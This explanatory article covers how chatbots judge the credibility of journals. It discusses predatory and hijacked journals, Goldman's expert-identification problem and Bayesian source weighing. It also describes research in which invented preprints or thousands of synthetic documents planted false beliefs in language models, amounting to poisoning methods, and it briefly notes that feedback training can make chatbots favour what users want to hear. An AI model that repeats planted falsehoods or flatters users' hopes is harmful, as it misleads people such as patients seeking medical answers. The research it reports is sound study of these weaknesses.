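# How AI systems trained on text judge the credibility of journals and other sources

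## What an AI system can and cannot check about a source

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. People ask these chatbots about medicine, law, history and the news. Nearly everything a model can state about the world comes from what other people wrote rather than from firsthand observation. The quality of its answers depends a good deal on which writers and publications it relies on, and some publications are careless or fake.

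*Predatory journals* (Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey, 2019) describes a breast cancer patient, referred to as Jane, who had exhausted radiotherapy, chemotherapy and the other standard treatments. Her alternative-medicine practitioner showed her an article about vitamin infusions, and both of them took it as real grounds for hope. Jane's son-in-law, who co-wrote *Predatory journals*, saw that the journal that published the infusion article had probably never vetted it.

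Most patients don't have a son-in-law like this. Suppose Jane had asked a chatbot whether vitamin infusions treat breast cancer, and the only support for the claim was this one paper in a little-known journal. The chatbot's ability to evaluate the paper would depend on its training and tools.

### Where a model's answer comes from

Pretraining is the first of two broad stages in training a language model. It uses an enormous body of text to adjust the model's internal numbers so that the model predicts each next word (or piece of a word) a little better. The model picks up facts as a by-product, because a model that reliably completes "the capital of France is" has in effect stored the answer. Much of the text comes from the open web. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University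 of Gothenburg, says the main source for commercial models is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2007.

In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. This shapes habits such as when the model refuses, how much it hedges and whether it cites sources. As a side effect, fine-tuning on human feedback can make a model favour answers that suit the user's beliefs over true ones, according to researchers quoted in LBC's *AI chatbots often 'hallucinate' and give inaccurate medical information, study says*. This matters especially for someone in Jane's position, who badly wants the answer to be yes.

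A model's stored knowledge is what it can state from training alone. Retrieval means fetching documents at the time of the question and adding them to the model's input. This distinction creates three situations, and a test result from one may not apply to another.

A model alone has only the knowledge it gained from its training data. It may be able to state that a certain publisher has a bad reputation, but it cannot check whether the journal's website exists today or whether the journal withdrew the paper last month. An obscure journal may barely appear in the training data. The model may still answer fluently in all these cases. In an audit published in *BMJ Open* and reported by LBC, researchers put 50 medical questions to five chatbots. Half of the answers were "problematic", and the citations were often incomplete or invented. The researchers attributed this to chatbots inferring by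 default from patterns in their training data rather than consulting live sources. They also cited earlier work in which only 32% of more than 500 citations from ChatGPT, ScholarGPT and DeepSeek were accurate. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, so Jane's question would have involved both their stronger and weaker topics. LBC names the products but not their versions or the test dates, so these figures can't be taken as rates for current models.

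A model with search can also open the journal's page, follow the paper's DOI (the article's registered identifier) and check a database of withdrawn papers. Whatever else the search returns becomes part of its input.

Osmanovic Thunström's experiment shows why it matters how a falsehood reaches an AI system. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted before any review) about "bixonimania", an invented eyelid condition. By April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was blaming blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched. The preprints thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one said outright that the whole paper was made up.

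Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mostly to training data, though she also mentions live internet access. The dates perhaps favour live access, at least for Copilot, which is part of Microsoft's search engine Bing, because a few months is a short time to crawl a blog post, train a model on it and release the product. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, but the remedy depends on it. Taking a false page down will usually remove it from search results in time, whereas a falsehood the model learned in training can last until the developer trains it again.

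A model that can also run code has one more kind of check. It can recompute a paper's percentages, and if the authors published their data and their program it can rerun the whole analysis. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls this computational reproducibility: the same data and code should give consistent results. Computational reproduction, then, is rerunning a study's analysis on its original data. Replication is repeating a study with new data to see whether the finding recurs. For Jane's question that would mean giving infusions to new patients, which no chatbot can do. (Where a finding concerns software itself, a system with code tools can sometimes generate fresh data. Cancer treatment is not such a case.)

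### What a journal adds, and how that can fail

A scientific journal selects and publishes research papers. In peer review, an editor sends each promising manuscript to specialists in the field, who advise accepting it, rejecting it or asking for changes. The reviewers read the manuscript closely but seldom repeat the work, so a paper that passes has only withstood their criticism.

A predatory journal misrepresents its editorial practices, typically taking authors' fees without real peer review, though specialists dispute where to draw the boundary. The definition that Grudniewicz and colleagues agreed in 2019, after a meeting of 43 participants from ten countries, leaves out the quality of peer review. They thought bad review was common in such journals but impossible to assess, because many legitimate journals also keep reviewers' comments private. Neither a professor nor a chatbot can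 see those comments from outside, so both have to judge a journal from signs such as its fees, its editors and the claims it makes about itself.

A hijacked journal is a website that imitates a real journal. It copies the journal's appearance, title, ISSN (the journal's registered number) and other details, or takes over its old web address. Orduña-Malea (2025) reported in *Fake scientific journals are here to stay* that the leading list of hijacked journals had 380 entries in October 2025. By mid-2026, Retraction Watch, the news site that helps maintain the list, counted more than 450.

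A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper it published. *Amending the Scientific Record*, from the publisher MDPI, quotes the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which writes guidelines for journals, as reserving retraction for articles so flawed that readers cannot rely on their findings. Retraction Watch's database lists over 68,000 retractions. COPE has since revised its 2019 guidelines. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* quotes COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, who gave as the main reason "systematic problems with the peer review process, such as paper mills", which are businesses that produce and sell fake papers. So even a paper that passed review at an honest journal may be unreliable.

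A bad venue does not prove that a paper is false. Orduña-Malea points out that some researchers do sound work and then send it to a counterfeit site by mistake.

### Goldman's novice

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the problem of identifying experts to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In Goldman's version, a novice hears two people who claim expertise contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none he trusts enough to use, and must decide whom to believe without first becoming an expert. A scientist judging another scientist has an easier task because she can compare her colleague's statements with what she already knows.

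A language model falls somewhere between the scientist and the novice. It can state far more oncology than most patients can, so it can compare a strange paper with its stored knowledge, much as the scientist does. But that knowledge came from documents, some of them perhaps no better than the paper in question. On a new or obscure finding, the model is in the same position as the novice.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

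- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- track records

All of these can reach a reader in writing. They do not survive the journey equally well.

Evidence from arguments carries over best to a model, which can take in the full paper and every published reply, while Goldman's novice often gets only a newspaper's short version. But many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that they belong to the expert's field and the novice has no way of finding out whether they are true. A reader who was not in the clinic cannot check whether the tumours in Jane's article really shrank. The novice can still draw an indirect inference. If one expert answers every objection and her rival never manages to, that is some sign of superior expertise. This inference needs an actual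 dispute, though, and a paper that nobody noticed has not had one. Goldman also warns against mistaking quickness and smoothness for mastery, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have both. Polish is even easier to produce in writing, because anyone can get it from a language model.

Credentials consist largely of text and are easy to forge. Osmanovic Thunström gave her disease an invented author at an invented university because she expected universities to rank highly as sources. Grudniewicz and colleagues report that predatory journals misstate who sits on their editorial boards and falsely claim memberships. A model can only try to recall a credential from its training unless it has search, which lets it look in a place the journal does not control, such as the editor's university page.

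An AI system can identify a source's interests when someone declares them or when they are obvious from the text. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes researchers who asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, all conditions linked to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. A provider's commercial interest in a treatment it offers is among the easiest to spot, so the chatbots seem to have failed more at weighing evidence than at accessing it.

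Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He imagines a forecast of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people today could only guess whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone whose forecasts keep coming true has shown expertise to people who lack it. A system trained on text learns of the eclipse only from other people's reports, so its check on one source depends on further sources. That is tolerable when many witnesses with no stake in the matter wrote down what they saw. It does little for Jane, because her journal's track record may never have been written down.

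Agreement among experts needs some arithmetic.

### Putting numbers on a check

Any test of sources can miss a bad source or flag a good one. Sensitivity is the share of bad sources the test flags, and specificity is the share of good sources it does not flag. The base rate is the share of bad sources in the group being tested, and precision is the share of flagged sources that are bad.

In an invented example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 journals, 100 of which are predatory. It flags 90 of the predatory journals and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so its precision is only 50%. If just 10 of the 1,000 were predatory, it would flag 9 of them and 99 sound journals, and its precision would drop to about 8%. Accuracy measured on a test set that is half predatory journals can therefore be much higher than the share of warnings that are correct in real use.

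Behind this lies a general rule for changing one's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it (the posterior odds). The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the first example, the prior odds that a journal is predatory are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A flag is nine times as probable for a predatory journal (90%) as for a sound one (10%), so the posterior odds are 1 to 1, the same 50% as before.

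The rule shows how a source's interests can weaken its evidence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Assume for simplicity that half the drugs in each group were worthwhile. The companies' reports avoided an unfavourable conclusion 95% of the time, so even if every worthwhile drug got such a report, 90% of the worthless ones must have got one too. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, and a reader who was 50% confident that a drug was worthwhile should become at most 53% confident. For the nonprofit reports, the same reasoning allows a ratio of about 4.2 and a rise to 81%. The companies' reports are weaker evidence because most would have avoided an unfavourable conclusion even if the drug were worthless. However, companies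 may sponsor studies of better drugs, which would make this comparison unfair to them.

Agreement works in a similar way. Let X and Y be two sources that both assert a claim H. Their joint likelihood ratio is a product:

[P(X asserts H, if H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

If Y repeats whatever X asserts, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y adds no evidence. Goldman notes that this can happen even if Y doesn't copy X every time. If Y follows X in 80% of cases, whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is also 1. Y adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with X when X is right, for instance because Y ran a separate experiment or seriously tested X's reasons.

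One journal article cited the bixonimania preprints, and Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made the condition look more real to the models. On Goldman's account the citation should have counted for nothing, since the article's authors had plainly not checked. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and objects that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is open to doubt, because a source that chooses carefully whom to repeat does seem to add something by repeating them.

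### The questions in order

Anyone assessing Jane's paper, person or program, has five questions to answer. The order matters, because a mistake early on spoils the later answers.

1. Is the site genuine? If it is an imitation, the journal's good name belongs to somebody else and is no evidence about the paper.
2. Is the venue reputable? A genuine site can still belong to a journal that prints whatever its authors pay for.
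3. Does the paper stand? The journal may have retracted it, or its figures may not add up.
4. Has anyone tested the finding? Other teams may have given the infusions to new patients, or nobody may have tried.
5. What follows when sources disagree? If a cancer hospital's guidance contradicts the paper, the assessor has to decide how much weight each deserves and tell Jane how sure the answer is.

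## How training on text teaches a model which sources to trust

A chatbot comes out of training with impressions of many sources. Pretraining is not designed to create them. It rewards the model for predicting the next word, whether the article is fraudulent or careful. The model therefore has to learn about reliability from patterns in the text, the developer's choice of which text to include, or post-training.

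### What people write about a source

The simplest way for a model to learn which sources to trust is from direct statements about them. Librarians publish warnings about particular publishers, encyclopedia articles recount newspapers' scandals, and researchers complain on forums about journals that spam them. A model trained on enough of this text can repeat those judgments. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), which examines how models choose between conflicting sources, calls credibility based on third parties' reports "reputed credibility", a term from Fogg and Tseng (1999). Presumed credibility is based on general assumptions about a source, for instance that a government office is more dependable than an anonymous social media account.

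*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which take images as well as text, store judgements about the credibility of news outlets. For eight outlets, it finds that these judgements correlate with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources, but are somewhat miscalibrated. It treats the correlation as agreement with one contested, English-centred standard. The correlation does not show whether the models learned these judgements from descriptions of the outlets or from the outlets' own articles.

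A model that can repeat a warning about a journal may still have learned just as much from the journal's articles. The warning and the articles usually appear on different pages, and *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, notes that models often process only one document at a time during training. To protect the model, the warning would have to reduce how much the model learns from the articles whenever they appear.

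### An experiment with invented sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model internalizes more from a source that has been right before. By their definition, a model internalizes a statement if it treats the statement as true when it answers related questions. For example, a model that had internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell someone who wanted to see the tower to go to Rome.

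The researchers used a version of Pythia, an openly available language model, with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and wrote short definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here xyz is the alias, and qwerty is a tag, a random string of six characters that represents the source. Separate training texts contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (answer: queen).

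In the first stage of fine-tuning, one tag always marked reliable definitions and another always marked unreliable ones. If a definition with the first tag linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra. A definition with the second tag might link abc to Socrates, while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the UK. The definitions and questions were in separate documents, so the model had to connect them to benefit. By the end of this stage, it answered new questions about an alias better if it had seen a reliable definition than if it had seen none, and slightly worse if it had seen an unreliable one.

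The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases for new people, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. It included no questions, so nothing at this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The researchers then quizzed the model about the new people and scored its answers as if every definition were true. The model scored higher on the aliases with the reliable tag.

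The team describes the differences as small but significant. They ran the procedure 20 times with fresh tags and aliases, so the differences can't be due to any particular string. The differences grew when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

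The reliability of the tags also varied. When each tag was right half the time, the model did not use the tags and relied on whether a definition fitted the questions. When each was right 95% of the time, it relied more on the tag than on the fit. It internalized false definitions with the usually reliable tag more than true definitions with the usually unreliable one, much as a reader might accept an error because it appeared in a good journal.

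When the researchers asked directly for names, the model unexpectedly did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag when they merged the two stages into one. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable source.

### Why the tags made a difference

The researchers offer two mechanisms, which could both be at work. One concerns gradients. Each training text pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and that direction is the text's gradient. If a definition and the questions about the same alias push in similar directions, then learning the definition also improves the answers. The team compared directions using cosine similarity:

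cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two gradients. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. After the first stage, the new definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with their questions than those with the unreliable tag, although the model had not yet trained on any of them.

It is less clear why training would produce this alignment. Models normally learn from small batches of text, which is known to favour parameter settings where the gradients of different batches agree. The tag effect shrank as the researchers enlarged the batches, and it almost vanished when they put nearly all the data into one. But the model's answers also got worse overall, so the test doesn't establish whether small batches cause the alignment.

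The other proposed mechanism is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions slightly differently depending on their tags and learn to draw mostly on the reliable ones. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal activity. They used it to predict which tag had accompanied an alias, based on the model's activity while it answered a question about that alias. The probe failed with the standard word order (tag, alias, person) but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. In the standard set-up, then, the tag had influenced how much the model internalized, but the probe could not detect which tag it was. A failed probe is only some evidence that the information is missing.

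*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as a kind of inference in which the model arrives at the hypothesis that a source is reliable because it would explain the answers in the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a similar reading, in which the tags come to mean something like "true" and "false". They find this reading insightful but doubt that anyone could have used it to predict their results.

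### From random tags to real writing

The team's further tests suggest that the effect extends beyond one small model. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in Llama 2 (a 2023 model from Meta), in a tiny network trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image-recognition task.

These experiments are still far from real pretraining, and the researchers name their toy data as a limitation. Their training text contained questions that checked the definitions, and in the main experiment the tags perfectly predicted which definitions would pass. A predatory journal, by contrast, prints many true sentences, and hardly anyone checks its false ones in writing. On the direct questions, the effect also appeared only if the person's name came last in the definition. Real pages may name their sources anywhere or not at all. According to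 *The SMeL Test*, models learn from undifferentiated text without source information, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether writing style affects which of two contradictory facts a model favors. They invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer, and wrote contradictory biographies of them in different styles. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on the biographies and compared the probabilities it gave to the conflicting facts. The model favored the newspaper version over the social media version in 60.7% of comparisons and over the novelistic version in 63.9%, where 50% would mean no preference. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers. The model also favored correctly spelled text over badly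 spelled text in 59.5% of comparisons. It still favored newspaper style over novelistic style when the test sentences were novelistic, so it was not just matching their style.

These are modest preferences that a sensible reader shares. They don't protect against Jane's article, which presumably had the form of a scientific report, because a fake paper with correct spelling has the same favoured features as a real one.

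Li and colleagues also showed how such preferences could arise. They attributed conflicting biographies to two sets of invented newspapers, and added biographies that named no newspaper but supported one version or the other. Then they tested the model on people who had no such supporting biographies. If the unattributed biographies had supported both sets equally, the model showed almost no preference. If they had usually agreed with one set, the model favoured that set's claims about the new people. This experiment is closer to real reading than those using random tags, because the newspapers had names and the supporting text was ordinary prose.

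A model that learns to trust sources that agree with most of its training text can end up trusting sources that repeat popular errors. *TruthfulQA* (2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the model's training text, and warns that making models larger will not by itself solve the problem. Suppose most web pages about vitamin infusions came from clinics that sell them. A journal that praised infusions would then agree with most of the text about them, and could seem more trustworthy than a medical society that advised against them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the same danger for conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings.

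### When every document agrees

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used more lifelike documents and found little sign that the standing of the people behind a claim matters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger Meta model from 2024, on 40,000 AI-written documents supporting one false fact, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The AI-written documents imitated news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One false fact they tested was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

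The team then changed who appeared in the documents. One version used well-known people and institutions, another used plausible invented ones, and a third removed affiliations and other marks of credibility. The model adopted the false fact equally well from all three. Replacing technical vocabulary with lay language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. Whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly mattered more.

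This result is consistent with the experiment with tags, because the documents all agreed and the model never had to choose between a good source and a bad one. A famous name inside a document is also different from a label that has repeatedly predicted correct answers. Still, the result counts against the hope that a respected institution's backing gives a claim much extra weight in training.

Repetition mattered a great deal. Models typically adopted the false facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, each about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. For the more plausible facts, the team could use far fewer distinct documents and repeat them more often with little loss of effect. Copies apparently influence a model during training, even though they add no evidence by the formula for agreement in the previous section.

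The two blog posts and two preprints about bixonimania are far fewer than 2,000 documents, which is another reason to suspect that the chatbots' answers came from live search. The comparison is loose, though, because no existing text contradicted the invented disease, and a model may need less repetition to learn a claim that nothing contradicts.

### Putting the source back into the training text

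One obvious remedy for training text that has lost its source is to put the source back. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) does this with a method called MeCo, which places each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. The address helps the model tell a meme about the businessman Tim Cook from a biography or a financial report. The last 10% uses text without addresses so that the finished model can work without them. The method speeds up pretraining and improves performance on later tests.

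The researchers also tried hashing the addresses, which replaces each one with a meaningless code. They concluded that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Similarly, in the experiment with random tags, the model could learn that texts with the same tag had something in common without any information about what the tag meant.

Later work examined which labels are useful. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses with quality scores and labels for topic and format, and reports that the model's prediction error fell faster with addresses than in standard training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) examined the parts of the address separately. The domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, usually indicates format and quality, while the rest of the address tends to indicate the topic. Adding the domain alone helped less than adding the full address, so part of the benefit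 does not come from knowing who published the page. The model's internal attention went mostly to the opening "https://", which did not contribute to the improvement.

Learning to predict a source's text better doesn't necessarily make a model more sceptical of that source. A model could use a predatory journal's address to predict the journal's sentences very well and still repeat its claims to a patient. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention a result by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) that comes somewhat closer to trust, in which putting a fixed string in front of "useful" documents improved a model's answers about them. But usefulness there depended on how often documents covered a subject, not whether they were true. *The SMeL Test* suggests that more capable models trained with source labels could become better at judging sources, but describes the existing ones as small proofs of concept without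 modern post-training.

### Text that labels a claim as false

A label can also give a verdict on the claim itself, as a fact-check or a retraction does, but a model may still learn the claim that the verdict rejects. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a simple version of such labels by replacing their random tags with "is" and "is not". The "is" statements had a stronger effect when they asked the model who an alias stood for, but not when they asked about attributes such as the country where the person had lived. In their main experiment, too, the model partly internalized definitions that its own training questions contradicted. They suspect that the model associated the alias with the name simply because the two appeared next to each other.

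Slocum and colleagues challenged their model only after it had learned a false fact. They asked it to find what was false in a text consistent with that fact, and it typically failed except when the fact was among the least plausible.

The team also told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but this only slightly reduced its agreement with the false facts. Four rounds of argument with another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, usually did not change its answers either, except on some of the most implausible facts. The results could also depend on how the question was asked. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

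A model can also repeat a falsehood without absorbing it deeply. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on answers it had treated as false. The model then gave those answers, but in multiple-choice tests it still assigned more probability to the true ones. It absorbed a false fact more deeply when the fact was part of a coherent story than when the training instructed the model to assert it. Models may therefore absorb the claims of fraudulent papers deeply, because a fraudulent paper is a coherent story in which the method, patients and results all support the conclusion.

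Retraction notices are harder for a model to learn from than the labels and warnings in these experiments, because a notice is often in a separate document from the paper, and pages that repeated the paper's claim may never mention the retraction.

### What developers leave out and what they reward

Developers can also discard poor text before training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* describes how pages are scored for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages for training language models. Llama 3 rated 450,000 sample pages for educational value, from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational). These ratings were used to train a classifier, a smaller program that can score the rest of the collection. A developer can then drop pages below a chosen score.

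Filtering pages by their educational value should remove a good deal of spam. But a clear, well-organised lesson on the benefits of vitamin infusions might score well even if it is inaccurate. The method also passes one model's judgement of writing on to the next. It can only keep or remove a page, so it doesn't teach the next model to trust one remaining page more than another. It could even remove useful warnings, since a bare list of suspect journals is not very educational.

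Developers can also influence which sources a model trusts during post-training. If the people who rate answers prefer those that rely on major medical bodies, the model should learn to rely on these bodies more, or at least to name them more often. A rater sees the answer and perhaps its citations, but not the pretraining documents behind it, so a respectable citation could earn a good rating for a claim the model learned elsewhere. *Whose Facts Win?* acknowledges that preferences for particular sources may come from either pretraining or post-training. Outsiders can't easily tell which, or what effect any written guidance from the developer has.

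Example conversations can teach a model facts. Slocum and colleagues replaced their documents with invented chats in which an assistant stated a false claim. The chats worked as well as documents when the model trained on both sides of the conversation, but less well when it trained only on the assistant's side. In one chat, the assistant recommended a real baking textbook to support a false temperature. A model trained on this chat could learn the error and also learn to attribute it to a reputable source that never made it.

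### Recognising a journal but not its articles

In *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall (2026) tested how well models connect articles with the journals that published them. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021. Without access to search, the model had to guess each article's journal, year, first author's affiliation and number of citations. The prompt used "guess" because the model often left fields blank in a pilot that used "report".

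| Model | Correct journal, 951 uncited articles | Correct journal, 979 highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4% | 56.8% |

GPT-4.1, a larger model from April 2025, was tested on only these two sets. The highly cited articles had a median of 784 citations, so their journals' names must have appeared many times in other papers' reference lists. Five models with downloadable weights, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, correctly named the journal for between 24% and 40% of the highly cited articles and under 3% of the uncited ones.

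The remaining articles came from eight large journals, and the results varied widely among them. GPT-4o mini named the correct journal for 41.7% of the articles from *Physical Review B* but for only 0.3% (26 of 7,976) of those from *Energies*. The model probably got some answers right without remembering the article, since an abstract about the physics of solids already narrows the choice of journal, so a correct answer is weak evidence of recall. For affiliations, the model's most common guess in several of the sets was the placeholder "University of XYZ".

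Both OpenAI models are now old, and Thelwall expects larger models to guess better. A model with search can look up the answer instead of guessing. When Thelwall asked ChatGPT 5 about one of the *Energies* articles in October 2025, it found the correct journal, date and affiliation online.

A model may therefore describe a journal's reputation quite accurately and still be unable to say which of its beliefs came from that journal. Even when given the title and abstract, GPT-4.1 failed to identify the journal for 43% of the highly cited articles. A claim alone, such as that vitamin infusions shrink tumours, gives a model much less information. The failed probe in the experiment with tags suggests that this can happen because a source may affect what a model learns without the model keeping a usable record of the source.

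Thelwall sees an advantage in this. Someone who posts anonymous praise of a paper to raise the score an AI system gives it may fail because the system cannot connect the praise with the paper. The system would have the same difficulty with deserved criticism, and Thelwall suggests that this may be why models struggle to apply retraction notices to what they have learned.

If investigators expose Jane's journal as predatory next month, her practitioner can remember where he read about the infusions and think again. A chatbot that learned the same claim in pretraining could find the news by searching, but it couldn't reliably tell which of its other claims came from that journal. Any journal it names from memory as its source for the infusions claim is a guess that needs checking.

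## Checking that a site is what it claims to be

A journal builds a reputation under its name over many years, but anyone can put that name on a website. Suppose Jane's article about vitamin infusions had appeared under the title of a respected cancer journal. A chatbot might have correctly recalled that the journal is selective and widely cited, but that wouldn't support the article if the site belonged to a forger. A predatory journal uses its own name, so warnings about it can eventually damage its reputation, while an imitation site benefits from the reputation of the journal it copies.

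Sometimes a forger copies only part of a real publisher's name. Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026) describes Springer Journals Online, a business that emailed researchers offering co-authorship of forthcoming articles for a fee. It had no connection with Springer, the large scientific publisher.

### How forgers take a journal's name

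Abalkina explains in *Journal hijacking* that an imitation site works especially well against a print-only journal, because the fake is the only site anyone can find. Orduña-Malea mentions two early victims, *Archives des Sciences* and *Wulfenia*, which had no websites when forgers created fake ones.

A fraudulent publisher can take over a journal's web address if the journal lets it lapse. After the *Russian Law Journal* stopped publishing, a fraudulent publisher registered its expired address, set up a site under the same title and accepted hundreds of papers in different disciplines. Web of Science, a large index that universities use to find and count research, later listed them. An old link to the journal in a library catalogue or a model's training data would have led to the fraudulent site.

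Forgers prefer journals that have good credentials but are unfamiliar to most people. Being indexed in Web of Science or Scopus attracts authors, since employers often count publications in indexed journals. When a journal has few readers, few people know what its real site looks like, and a journal in a local language is even harder for foreign authors to check. Abalkina writes that cloning has been especially effective with Chinese journals. Different groups of forgers look for the same qualities, so they clone the same journals. The *Seybold Journal* has five clones, the most documented for any journal.

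Language models often have the least stored information about the journals that forgers prefer. The models that Thelwall tested rarely recognised articles that nobody had cited, and a niche journal is likely to have a similarly small presence in training text.

The text of a cloned site also contains clues. Many clones accept papers on any subject within days, and some list editorial boards that the forger invented or copied from another journal. The size of the fee is harder to interpret. Abalkina treats a charge as low as $25 an article as a warning sign, whereas Orduña-Malea puts the typical charge at €500 to €2,000 or more. A fee is a clearer sign when the real journal charges none. The editors of *International Development Planning Review*, for example, began receiving messages about publication fees that their journal did not charge.

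Clones of medical journals are harder to detect by their subject matter. In *Unveiling the Hidden Menace*, Dadkhah, Hegedűs and colleagues (2024) identified 21 such sites and downloaded 3,384 papers from the ten that were online and allowed downloads. Using software, they sorted the papers into about 18 main topics, all medical, including cancer. The clones mostly kept to the field of the journal they imitated, so a paper on infusions and tumours would not look out of place in the clone of a cancer journal.

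To make a new site look established, forgers fill its back issues with titles and abstracts that have no full paper behind them, or with articles taken from other clones. Abalkina found more than 60 hijacked addresses by looking for archives that contained the same papers, according to Retraction Watch. But she also reports archives of AI-generated articles, and this method would miss a forger who generates a new archive for every site, because the archives would have no papers in common.

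### How many clones there are

The main public record of hijacked journals is the Hijacked Journal Checker, a spreadsheet that Abalkina compiles and Retraction Watch (2022) publishes. Each row lists the clone's address beside the real journal's details. The spreadsheet started in May 2022 with a little over 100 entries. When it passed 400, Abalkina told Retraction Watch that she was adding 70 to 80 a year. It has kept growing since.

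Each entry in the Checker is a website, not a journal, so the journal *Degrés* has three entries. The Checker also keeps sites that have gone offline, because someone may later need to explain a strange citation. Pallás, Dadkhah and Dávid (2026), in *Hijacked medical journals and the risk to scholarly integrity*, started from a list of 380 and found that more than half were still active. The list therefore overstates how many known clones are running today. It also misses some clones. *A Decade in Hijacked Journals* points out that clones have appeared and vanished undetected, so nobody knows the true number or how fast it is growing.

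A cloned journal costs little to build, and Abalkina estimates that one with papers in Scopus could earn more than $1 million within several months.

### How fake papers reach genuine indexes and journals

Abalkina counted 67 hijacked journals that had got into Scopus since 2013. In 33 cases Scopus indexed papers from the clone. In 23 it gave the clone's address as the journal's home page, and in the remaining 11 it did both. According to Orduña-Malea, some of the false links arose because forgers posed as the journals' editors and asked the database's managers to change the address. Staff sometimes noticed the fraud only because a journal seemed to be publishing far more articles than its schedule allowed.

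Genuine journals then cite the clones' papers. In *Improper Legitimization of Hijacked Journals Through Citations*, Abalkina, Cabanac and colleagues searched articles from January 2021 to January 2022 for the names of 12 hijacked journals. They limited the search to journals on a Norwegian register of scientific publications, to exclude preprints and predatory journals. They found the names in 1,421 articles, checked each by hand, and confirmed that 828 (58%) cited a paper from a clone. The 828 articles came from 67 publishers and appeared at an average of about two a day.

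The 58% is a share of the articles that mentioned one of the 12 titles, not of all journal articles. The other 593 articles referred to the authentic journal or mentioned the title in some other way. An automated check that flagged every mention of a hijacked title would therefore have been wrong about 42% of the time, mostly by flagging references to the authentic journals.

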